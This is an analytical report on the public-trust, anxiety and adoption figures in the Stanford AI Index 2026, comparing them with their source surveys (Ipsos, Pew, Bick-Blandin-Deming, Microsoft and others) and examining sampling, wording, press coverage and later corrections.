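# Public Trust, Anxiety and the Expert-Public Divide in the Stanford AI Index 2026

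## The AI Index 2026 and the surveys behind its opinion figures

The AI Index is a yearly report on artificial intelligence from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and has tracked the field since 2017, according to HAI's launch article, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026). The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), came out on 13 April 2026. It has more than 400 pages and nine chapters, whose topics include research, technical performance, the economy, medicine, policy and public opinion. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International chair the steering committee. Most of its members work at universities, and a few work at companies, including Anthropic, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

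The AI Index staff mostly compile data that other organizations have gathered. The report's home page, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), describes the job as tracking, collating, distilling and visualizing data. The opinion chapter takes its material from the polling company Ipsos, the Pew Research Center (a US polling and research organization), the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, Elon University, a 50-state US survey named CHIP50, and LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts about AI from experts and the public. These sources asked different people different questions in different months, and the chapter presents their results side by side.

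### Where each figure comes from

Most public discussion of the 2026 edition focused on six results. Three come from Ipsos (2025), whose yearly AI Monitor polls people in about 30 countries. Two come from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, for which Pew Research Center asked US adults and a group of AI experts the same questions. The sixth, in the economy chapter, is the 53% adoption rate for generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. That figure comes from a tracker published by Harvard's Project on Workforce.

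| Figure | Source | Who answered | When | What they answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 53% adoption of generative AI | Harvard's Project on Workforce | People aged 18–64 in the US | Survey waves of 2025, pooled | Whether they use generative AI |
| 52% nervous | Ipsos | 23,216 online adults under 75 in 30 countries, plus a sample in China | 21 March–4 April 2025 | Agree: "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" |
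| 59% see more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos | As above | As above | Agree: "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks" |
| 73% of experts against 23% of the public | Pew Research Center | 1,013 AI experts living in the US; 5,410 US adults | Experts 14 August–31 October 2024; public 12–18 August 2024 | Whether AI will have a positive impact on "how people do their jobs" over the next 20 years |
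| 64% expect fewer jobs | Pew Research Center | 5,410 US adults | 12–18 August 2024 | Whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years |
| 31% trust their government | Ipsos | The US respondents only | 21 March–4 April 2025 | Agree: "I trust the government of ... to regulate AI responsibly" |

Pew surveyed the public 20 months before the Index appeared and finished surveying the experts more than 17 months before, so the best-known opinion figure in the 2026 edition describes the late summer and autumn of 2024. Evidence on how fast opinion changes is mixed. In a summary of the newer 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor carried by the Social Science Research Council (2026), the pollsters find that attitudes have shifted little since a jump between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when ChatGPT arrived. But a Gallup poll of Americans aged 14 to 29 found that the share excited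 about AI fell from 36% to 22% between 2025 and early 2026. A figure from 2024 may therefore still be about right for adults as a whole but badly out of date for young people.

Two of the Index's global figures also differ from the ones Ipsos, their source, published. Ipsos gives a 30-country average of 53% nervous and 56% seeing more benefits than drawbacks, while the Index gives 52% and 59%. According to a footnote in the Index, Ipsos supplied data for China that may not appear in its own reports, which could partly explain the difference. Adding one country could lower 53% to 52%, but it could not raise 56% to 59%. If all 31 countries count equally, China would have had to score about 149%, and even the most generous rounding leaves it well above 100%. Stanford HAI gives no other reason for the difference, which affects the chapter's first highlight, that optimism rose from 55% in 2024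 to 59% in 2025. With Ipsos's published average, the rise is one percentage point instead of four.

### What the 23% measures

The 23% is the share of US adults who expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. It does not measure how many like AI or think it will be good for the country.

Pew also asked about AI's effect on the country in general. The news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) that 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, against 56% of experts. Treating the 23% and the matching expert figure as general verdicts would therefore make the public seem slightly too optimistic and the experts much too optimistic, and would put the gap between them at 50 points instead of 39. Public optimism also varied by topic, with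 44% expecting a positive effect on medical care, so the 23% does not represent American optimism about AI as a whole.

The question about how people do their jobs doesn't measure expectations about the number of jobs. Someone can expect AI to make work easier or more productive and also expect it to leave fewer people in work. Among the experts, 73% were positive about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, but only 19% thought AI would lead to more jobs, and 39% thought it would lead to fewer.

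Some respondents choose a middle answer or are not sure, so if 23% expect a positive effect, that does not mean 77% expect a negative one. On the number of jobs, where the Index gives the full breakdown, 14% of the public expected not much difference and 16% were not sure. Together, 30% gave neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic answer to a question that people usually cite as a sign of pessimism.

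### Samples, margins and wording

A survey result can go wrong through the choice of people, through chance, or through the question. Pollsters have separate tools for each.

Pew's survey of the public uses a probability sample, drawn at random from a known population. Pew Research Center recruits members of its American Trends Panel by sampling home addresses across the country, which gives nearly all US adults some chance of selection. For an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, usually online, and the pollster picks from those volunteers. Such panels are cheap and make 30-country polls feasible, but their members may differ from the rest of the population. The Ipsos results describe "online adults" under 75, who make up most of the adult population in Sweden but a less representative group in India. The University of Melbourne's survey has the same limitation. According to a footnote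 in the Index, online surveys can overrepresent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies, though in the Melbourne study the differences between countries remained after controlling for age and education.

Pollsters correct part of this by weighting. If graduates make up half of a sample but a third of the population, each graduate's answer counts for less and everyone else's for more. Pew Research Center weights its public sample by gender, race, ethnicity, party, education and other traits. Weighting requires knowing the makeup of the population, and nobody has a census of AI experts, so Pew left the expert answers unweighted and does not treat them as representative of all AI experts. Weighting also corrects only for the traits a pollster includes. If people who join online panels are more enthusiastic about technology than others of the same age and education,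 weighting by age and education won't correct the difference.

Error due to chance is the easier problem because it can be calculated. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at 95% confidence is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), which for Pew's 5,410 adults is 1.3 percentage points. Pew Research Center (2025) reports 1.6 because weighting reduces precision somewhat. Applied to the public's 23%, this gives a range from 21.4% to 24.6%. If Pew repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges built this way would contain the true figure. Chance error in the public's figure is far too small to explain a 50-point gap. The margin does not account for a skewed panel or a leading question, and strictly speaking it has no clear meaning for an opt-in sample, however large.

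Ipsos asks people whether they agree with each statement separately, so the same person can agree with statements that express opposing feelings. In 2025, 53% agreed that AI products make them nervous and 52% agreed that they make them excited. These add up to 105%, so at least 5% of people must be both, and the real overlap is probably a good deal larger. In one question, Pew asks people to weigh the two feelings against each other, and that alone makes the results look quite different.

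Small changes in wording may also matter. Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI "responsibly". When Pew asked Americans that same year whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI "effectively", 44% expressed trust and 47% distrust. The samples also differ, so the wording may not explain the whole 13-point gap. But quoting only the 31% as the level of American trust would leave out a higher estimate from a careful survey.

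### Press coverage in April 2026

Most of the coverage focused on the gap between experts and the public. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) opened with the gap between people who build AI and people who live with it, and called it the report's most striking finding. The Hill, in a passage among the press mentions on Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page, wrote of "drastically different views" and correctly added that nervousness had risen slightly. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) said the perception gap might be the most revealing result.

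The gap between experts and the public is real, but two outlets got details of it wrong. The Decoder described the 73% and the 23% as views of AI's impact on the job market, the misreading discussed above. The Next Web compared the 10% of Americans who are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life with the 56% of experts who expect AI to have a positive impact on the country. Those figures come from different questions, and the public's figure on the experts' question was 17%. Both outlets also gave the 53% as a share of "the population" without naming a country. It is hard to blame them for this, since Stanford's own summary does the same, and its next sentence gives a US adoption rate of 28.3% from another source.

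Some headlines also reported trends that the data cannot show. The Next Web described the gap between experts and the public as "widening", but the Index has only one Pew survey of the two groups, from 2024, which cannot show change over time. The Decoder's headline used the phrase "declining public trust", but Ipsos first asked about trust in government regulation in 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 31%. The share who trust companies to protect their personal data was 48% in the Index's chart, up from 47% the year before.

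### What Stanford has changed since

Some of the confusion began in the chapter itself, and Stanford has since corrected part of it. In the April version, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a highlight introduced the 50-point gap with the words "On jobs alone". In the full report as of August 2026, the phrase is "On how people do their jobs". The same highlight originally said that experts and the public disagreed "on nearly everything" except that AI "will hurt elections and personal relationships", a line that The Next Web quoted. The survey figures behind it were the shares expecting a positive impact: 9% of the public and 11% of experts for elections, and 7% and 22% for personal relationships. These low shares are weaker evidence for the claim than high shares expecting harm would be, and the revised highlight drops the claim.

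Other corrections concern plain errors:

- The April highlights had experts forecasting that generative AI would assist 80% of US work hours by 2030. The correct figure is 18%. In the body of the chapter, the forecast for 2027 went from 18% to 8%.
- A chart of whether people expect AI to create or eliminate jobs actually contained the results of a different question, on innovation against regulation. The right chart now stands in its place.
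- In a chart of occupations at risk, the values for experts and the public had changed places for five of the ten occupations. For teachers, the April chart had 43% of experts and 31% of the public expecting fewer jobs; it was the other way around.
- China no longer appears in a list of Southeast Asian countries.

Neither the revised chapter nor its web page, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which carries the new wording, has a correction notice, so readers who saved the April file are not told that it is out of date. Some errors also remain. The revised chapter puts the yearly rise in nervousness at 2 points on one page and 3 on another. Lynch still says optimism rose to 59% "from 52%", but 52% is the 2022 figure, not the previous year's. The text description of the chart on trust in governments gives 91% for Singapore, while the chart shows 81%.

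## How many people use generative AI, and how fast that happened

The 53% figure covers Americans aged 18 to 64, not the whole world. The tracker behind it draws on the Real-Time Population Survey, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Generative AI Usage at Work and Home*. Economists Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard run the survey's questions on AI.

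The 53% figure in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) comes from a chart that pools each year's survey waves, and no single wave gave that rate. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* lists quarterly rates for 2025 of 48.0%, 51.9%, 54.5% and 55.9%, with a simple average of 52.6%. People also quote 54.6%, from *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), which reported a rise of 10 points in 12 months.

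A worldwide rate of 53% would be hard to believe. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which the Index staff also use, estimates that 16.3% of people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Microsoft's method does give much lower rates than the survey, including a rate of 28.3% for the United States. If its world figure is too low by the same proportion as its US figure, the corrected rate would still be only about 30%.

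### How the survey counts users

The respondents come from an opt-in panel of about 15 million people run by the commercial survey company Qualtrics. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming describe how they try to make this sample resemble the country. Qualtrics targets its invitations by age, income and other traits, and drops people who rush through the questions or won't promise to give their best answers. The economists then weight the remaining responses to match the Current Population Survey (CPS), the US government's monthly survey of the labor force. The August and November 2024 waves had 5,014 and 5,329 responses. Before weighting, they included too few people aged 18 to 24 and too few with no education beyond high school.

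Online panels may overrepresent technology enthusiasts, and weighting can't remove that bias. Bick and colleagues put the same questions to a second online panel in December 2024 and got 40.7%, against 39.6% in their own survey. The similar results suggest the Qualtrics panel they used isn't unusual, but both panels could have the same bias. Their comparison with Pew Research Center is more useful, because Pew's probability sample includes people without internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27% of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29% using it that August and November. The dates and questions differ, so an error of a few points could go unnoticed, but a very large one probably wouldn't.

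Respondents read a definition of generative AI with examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini, then say whether they had heard of it before. In 2024, 25.5% said no and skipped the remaining questions, so anyone who used a chatbot without recognizing the concept was not counted as a user. The others answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" if they have a job, and to a similar question about use outside work. Respondents count as users if they answer yes to either question.

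Neither question specifies a time period, so an office worker who opens ChatGPT every morning and a retiree who tried it last month may both say yes. Follow-up questions partly separate them. In late 2024, 9.2% of all respondents had used generative AI every day of the previous week, and 23.1% had used it on some days. Another 7.3% called themselves users but hadn't used it that week.

The economists have since raised their estimate for late 2024. It was 39.6% in the February 2025 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), but the abstract of the October 2025 revision gives 45%, with no explanation of the change. The online series now shows 44.6% for the third quarter of 2024 and 46.3% for the fourth. Sampling error on nearly 10,000 answers is about one point, so a change of more than five points presumably comes from how the economists process the answers. This makes the exact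 level much less reliable than the upward trend, which has continued through every quarter.

### The comparison with the PC and the internet

In October 1984, CPS interviewers began asking Americans whether they used a computer at work and at home. Bick and colleagues modeled their AI questions on these, which is a strength of the study because such comparisons often measure one product by sales and another by users. For the internet, they use CPS surveys from 2001 onward and estimates from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) that go back to 1995.

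They then compare the technologies at the same number of years after the first mass-market product. They count from August 1981 for the PC, when IBM released its PC. For the internet, they count from April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation closed its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic. For generative AI, they count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Technology | Year of the figure | Years since launch | Share of people using it | Share of workers using it for work |
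| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PC | 1984 | 3 | 20% | 25% |
| Internet | 1997 | 2 | 20% | No separate figure |
| Internet | 2002 | 7 | 60% | No separate figure |
| Generative AI | 2024 | 2 | 45% | 32% |
| Generative AI | 2025 | 3 | 53% | 36% |

The generative AI rows average the quarterly rates in the current series. After three years, 53% of working-age Americans used generative AI, compared with 20% for the PC. The published text has no year-three figure for the internet, but a straight line between 20% in year two and 60% in year seven gives an estimate of 28%, about 25 points below generative AI.

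Counting in whole calendar years slightly understates how quickly people adopted generative AI compared with computers. The middle of 2025 was about two years and seven months after ChatGPT's release, while the CPS interviewers asked about computers three years and two months after IBM launched its PC.

The study's comparison of how fast AI and the PC spread at work has changed between versions. In the February 2025 version, about 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, and 25% had used computers after three. Bick and colleagues concluded that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. All of AI's lead came from use outside work, where the rates were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. Many people still repeat this conclusion, but the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (*Management Science*, 2026) says that AI has spread faster than the PC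 at work too. The revised data in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* support this, with rates of 33.3% and 31.0% for the two quarters of late 2024 and an average of 36.5% for 2025.

Generative AI also spread much faster in South Korea than the early internet did, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which uses a representative survey of Korean workers.

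### How well the comparison holds up

The choice of launch dates doesn't affect the comparison much, though Bick and colleagues say they chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. Apple, Commodore and Tandy were all selling popular computers by 1977. Counting from then would make 1984 the PC's seventh year, and only 20% of people were using one by that point, so PC adoption would look even slower. One could also argue that generative AI began before ChatGPT. But the internet reached 52% in its sixth year on the straight-line estimate, so generative AI would have to date from 2019 for the two to be about level in 2025.

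Researchers can also compare technologies at the same level of use, which avoids relying on launch dates. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) does this for 16 European countries, using a survey that asks about use in the last three months. The paper examines who uses each technology rather than how fast each one spread, but asking about a fixed period would also make the American figures easier to interpret.

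Price is a more serious problem for the comparison. A PC was expensive, and getting online meant buying a modem and paying for a connection, whereas ChatGPT has a free version. Bick and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason for AI's lead outside work, and their explanation is consistent with the adoption figures. AI's lead over the PC was 11 points in year three at work, where employers bought the computers, but already 29 points in year two outside work.

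Generative AI also spread through devices and internet connections that people already had. By 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, so nearly all of them could try ChatGPT the day it came out. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the company that makes the chatbot Claude, lists existing digital infrastructure among the reasons for AI's rapid adoption, along with its usefulness and the fact that it requires no training. Another free service for existing devices, such as web search, might be a closer historical match, but the AI Index's chart doesn't include one. The chart is good evidence that generative AI reached people quickly, but it does little to show that they valued it more than they had valued the PC.

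Adoption figures also depend on how much use counts as adoption. Goldman (2024), in *Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption*, reports that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, called the first version of the study a "hype case study". He pointed out that its 40% would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month. He added that people who spent thousands of dollars on an early PC used it more than once a month. He thought the pace of adoption was "glacial" compared with what AI's promoters had predicted.

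Narayanan is right that a yes to the survey question can mean very little. The CPS question about computers didn't ask how often people used them either, but the cost of a PC probably kept most casual users out of the count. Still, the limerick writer was not typical even in 2024, when about four in five users had used generative AI in the previous week. His argument is stronger for how intensively people use AI at work. Of those who used it for their jobs, 34% had used it every workday of the previous week, and only 32% spent an hour or more on the days they used it. Bick and colleagues estimate in the journal version that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all US work hours in late 2024.

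### Why the United States also ranks 24th, at 28.3%

The same chapter of the Index has the United States in 24th place with an adoption rate of 28.3%. This comes from Microsoft's January 2026 report, and Microsoft did not get it by asking people. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method, which starts from usage data that Windows computers send to the company. For each country they calculate:

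AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

To find the share of Microsoft users who use AI, Misra and colleagues look for visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They include only people with at least 90 minutes of usage in a month, which they say stops infrequent users from lowering the AI figure. That makes sense only if the 90 minutes refer to use of the computer or browser in general, not just AI. The cutoff therefore probably raises the American figure rather than explaining why it is so low.

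They then adjust for people who have no PC or tablet. To add phones, which the Windows data don't cover, they assume that AI use is divided between phones and computers in the same proportion as web traffic. Some people use AI on both, so they subtract an estimated overlap. If 20% of a population used AI on computers and 10% on phones, they would subtract 2% (20% of 10%) and report 28%. They acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger, which would make their totals slightly too high. They also acknowledge that the assumptions about phones are hard to check.

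The 53% is the share of people aged 18 to 64 who say they use generative AI, and the 28.3% is an estimate for people aged 15 to 64, based on the sites that Windows users visit. Neither is a correction of the other. But 28.3% is almost certainly too low as an estimate of the share of people who ever use AI. The result from Pew's probability sample, discussed below, is much closer to that of the survey by Bick and colleagues. The assumption about phones is one possible cause, since many people may chat with AI mostly on their phones even if they browse the web on a computer.

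Microsoft's figures are better for comparing countries because the same method covers 147 economies, but a country's exact rank means little. Seven countries, from Denmark in 20th place (28.7%) to Italy in 26th (27.8%), are within one percentage point of each other, and the adjustments to the data are much bigger than that. Where few Windows users agree to share data, as in parts of Europe, Misra and colleagues mix the country's own rate with the global average. If a country's users agree at half the average rate, its estimate is exactly midway between its own rate and the global average.

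The two kinds of measurement give very different results when South Korea is compared with the United States. According to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, which takes its American figures from Bick and colleagues' survey, adoption in Korea is roughly twice the American rate across comparable categories. In Microsoft's data for the second half of 2025, adoption is 30.7% in Korea and 28.3% in the United States. The Korean study covers workers and Microsoft's data cover everyone of working age, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the discrepancy.

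The Index staff copied the American figure correctly but made several mistakes with the rest of Microsoft's data:

- They give the United Arab Emirates 54% in the chapter highlights and "above 54%" in the text. Microsoft has 64.0%, and so does the Index's own ranking chart.
- They put the European average at about 27% and the North American one at about 22%. Misra and colleagues have them the other way around.
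- They describe the estimates as "survey-based".
- They place the United States in the "lower half" of the global ranking. It is in the lower half of a chart of the top 30. Among 147 economies, 24th place is in the top sixth.

The last mistake matters most, because the Index staff then connect the low US ranking with Americans' caution about AI. The US rate is well above the world average, though it is low for such a rich country, as Misra and colleagues also say.

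### Use in 2026

All of these measures have risen since the Index staff collected their data.

| Source | Who | When | What counts as use | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bick and colleagues | US adults aged 18–64 | Second quarter of 2026 | Say they use generative AI | 61.8% |
| Bick and colleagues | Employed adults aged 18–64 | Second quarter of 2026 | Say they use it for their job | 45.2% |
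| Pew Research Center | All US adults | February 2026 | Say they use AI chatbots | 49% |
| Pew Research Center | All US adults | February 2026 | Use chatbots daily | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | Employed adults | February 2026 | Use chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |
| Microsoft | US working-age population | First quarter of 2026 | Estimate from Windows data | 31.3% |

The Pew figures are from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults. Bick and colleagues put use at 57.9% in the same quarter, nine points above Pew's 49%. Age probably explains much of the gap. Pew includes people over 64, whom the other survey leaves out, and it found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and older. Pew also asked only about chatbots, while Bick and colleagues asked about every kind of generative AI. The results agree fairly well given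 how differently the two teams find their respondents.

Pew's rate was 33% in 2024, but the 16-point rise since then is approximate because the earlier survey asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots. The figure for daily use is more informative. About half of chatbot users now use one every day, including 4% of adults who do so almost constantly, so Narayanan's objection is weaker than it was in 2024. Use has grown even though 63% of the same respondents think AI is advancing too quickly.

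Microsoft's estimate of AI usage has also risen. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts usage at 17.8% worldwide and 31.3% in the United States, which moved from 24th place to 21st. The United Arab Emirates still leads, with 70.1%.

Surveys of companies give lower figures than surveys of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs that November. Both figures can be true, because a survey of firms counts a bakery with three employees as much as a bank, and employees often use chatbots that their employer never bought. The Census Bureau also asked about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

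Bick, Blandin and Deming's newest paper, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), examines what the 45% of workers are doing with AI. It describes AI use as widespread but shallow, based on nearly 14,000 workers surveyed between August 2025 and May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, with rates from 5.3% among animal caretakers to 87.3% among computer and information research scientists. But among individual tasks, such as preparing research reports, fewer than 3% are done with AI by a majority of the people who do them. Occupation, age, education and sex were all weak guides to whether a particular person uses AI. Experience was more informative, since workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks.

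## Whether Americans view AI favorably

More Americans use AI every year, but their opinion of it has not improved. In polls from 2026, the share who answer positively ranges from 9% to 46%. Much of that spread arises because some polls ask how people feel about AI, some ask whether they expect it to cause harm, and others ask whether they view it favorably overall.

### Pew's yearly question

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. People can say they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series.

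| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The concerned share rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, while the middle group shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5. Since then the concerned share has stayed between 50% and 52%. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points, so changes that small could easily be due to chance.

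Pew's panel is a probability sample, but most of the people Pew invites never join it. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 86% of the panel members sampled in June 2026 completed the survey, but the cumulative response rate was 3% because it also accounts for everyone who ignored the original invitation, declined to join or later dropped out. Even after weighting, people willing to take surveys for years may feel differently about technology than other Americans, which is a reason to doubt the exact level of concern. It is a weaker reason to doubt the increase, since Pew recruited its panel in much the same way before and after.

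### Why concern jumped in 2023

Pew changed the question's wording a year too early to explain the jump in concern. In 2021, the question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Pew Research Center, 2026). By December 2022, Pew was using the present wording, and concern had changed by one point. The 14-point rise came later, between two surveys that asked the same question. The new wording matters more for claims about excitement since 2021, because 3 points of the 9-point drop came in the year the wording changed.

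OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so many respondents had probably not tried it or heard much about it. By the following summer, the share who had heard a lot about AI had risen from 26% to 33%. But greater awareness alone can't explain the jump in concern. In December 2022, people who had heard a lot were less concerned (31%) than people who had heard a little (39%). If those levels had stayed the same, growing awareness would have left national concern flat or slightly lower. Instead, Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports concern at 47% among those who had heard a lot and 58% among those who had heard a little.

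Perhaps people were judging something new. A commentator quoted by the news site TechNewsWorld argued that respondents in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies". When Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Pew lists no earlier answers to compare, so this explanation is partly a guess. But it fits the later trend, in which the share who had heard a lot about AI kept rising, to 48% in early 2026, while concern stayed level. If news about AI steadily made people more worried, concern should have kept rising too. A single change in what the term brings to mind would raise concern once and then leave it level.

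### Five surveys, five questions

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026) of Our World in Data, a website that publishes data on global problems, compared Pew's result with four other recent surveys. He included only probability samples. Quinnipiac University called random phone numbers, and the other pollsters used online panels recruited at random.

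| Pollster | Date and sample, 2026 | Subject of the question | Options and results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew | June, 3,488 adults | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | More excited 9%; equal 37%; more concerned 52% |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May, 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more good or more harm | More good 9%; equal 52%; more harm 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March, 1,330 adults | AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years | Very or somewhat positive 17%; equal 32%; somewhat or very negative 42%; not sure 9% |
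| Quinnipiac University | March, 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's own day-to-day lives | More good 34%; more harm 55%; no opinion 11% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | October, 2,545 adults | Whether AI is a good or bad thing for society | "Extremely good" 2%; "extremely bad" 17%; the rest gave milder answers or none |

The Annenberg row comes from the winter survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). Roser used the center's summer survey, which repeated the question. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys he used.

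In polls that offered a middle answer, 32% to 52% of people chose it and 9% to 17% gave the positive answer. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 34% were positive. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about good and harm, but the middle option may not explain the whole difference between Gallup's 9% and Quinnipiac's 34%. If it did, Gallup's middle group would lean toward optimism, because without that option about 25 points would go to "more good" and 16 to "more harm".

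But the subject also differed, since Gallup asked about AI generally and Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives. The subject can matter a lot even when the options stay the same. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 43% expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, but only 27% expected this in education. The middle option probably lowers the positive share a good deal, but these surveys can't show by how much. To measure the effect, a pollster would have to give each version of one question to a random half of the same sample.

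Quinnipiac also asked about excitement and concern separately. It found that 35% of adults were very or somewhat excited and 80% were very or somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. Many of these people probably would not count as excited on Pew's question.

The surveys differ more on how much opinion changed over the past year. The share of Americans who told Pew they were concerned rose by only 2 points between 2025 and 2026, while Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who see more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, close to its 2023 level of 40%. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%. Part of that increase came from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%.

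Pew's question may be a poor measure of whether Americans' views of AI have recently worsened, because people who were already more concerned than excited in 2025 would give the same answer even if they had since become much more worried.

### Why Navigator found an even split

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reports much more favorable views. In its poll of 1–5 October, 46% viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably. The question differed from the one in Roser's comparison, and the type of sample very probably did too.

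Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* describes a main sample of 1,000 registered voters for an earlier poll in the series, conducted in December 2025. The polling firm Global Strategy Group recruited them from an opt-in online panel and checked them against a voter file. If the October poll used the same method, its results describe registered voters who join survey panels, so "Americans" in the headline is too broad.

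Opt-in panels can produce large errors. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's probability panel. There is little sign that Navigator's panel has too many AI enthusiasts, which is the obvious worry here. Among its respondents, 22% said they never use AI. In the summer probability survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 21% had not used or interacted with AI in the past month. The two questions aren't identical, but a panel full of enthusiasts should have produced a figure much lower than 22%.

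The wording seems to me the likelier cause, or at least the larger one.

 

A favorability question asks for an overall impression, with no middle option and no mention of harm or concern. Someone who likes ChatGPT but fears for the job market can honestly answer "favorable". Another poll of voters suggests that answers also depend heavily on the subject. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports for Fox News that voters thought AI hurts rather than helps people's daily lives by only 5 points, but privacy by 50 points.

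Wording may not explain everything, since Quinnipiac also left out the middle option and still found a 21-point lead for harm. Timing adds some uncertainty too. Navigator's September figures were 42% favorable and 51% unfavorable. Chance alone can move a result by about 4 points between two samples of 1,000, so the rise in favorable views may be due to chance, though the 6-point fall in unfavorable views is harder to dismiss. Republicans went from 47% to 54% favorable within the month, and Navigator notes that President Trump had recently held a summit with technology companies.

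### Society, oneself and human survival

Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on them personally. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about AI's impact over the next 20 years. For themselves, 23% expected a positive effect and 31% a negative one. For society, 16% expected a positive effect and 40% a negative one, while 4% expected a very positive effect and 20% a very negative one.

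One possible reason is that people judge their own future partly by experience, such as a chatbot helping them with a letter, and society's future mostly by the news. Respondents were also less sure how AI would affect them personally (19% could not say) than how it would affect society (13%).

Two probability surveys found that nearly two-thirds of adults think AI is advancing too quickly. The share was 63% in Pew's survey and 64% in a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that a quarter of AP-NORC respondents found the pace about right and 8% found it too slow. In Pew's survey, those shares were 19% and 2%, and 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to about 97%, so it apparently did not offer "not sure". People without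 a firm view seem to have mostly chosen "about right" or "too slow", which would explain why the "too fast" share barely differs.

Americans' worries about AI extend to human extinction, but how much worry polls find depends heavily on the question. Roser reports that in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". He concludes that most Americans believe this risk exists. That is fair if "risk" includes a small chance, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

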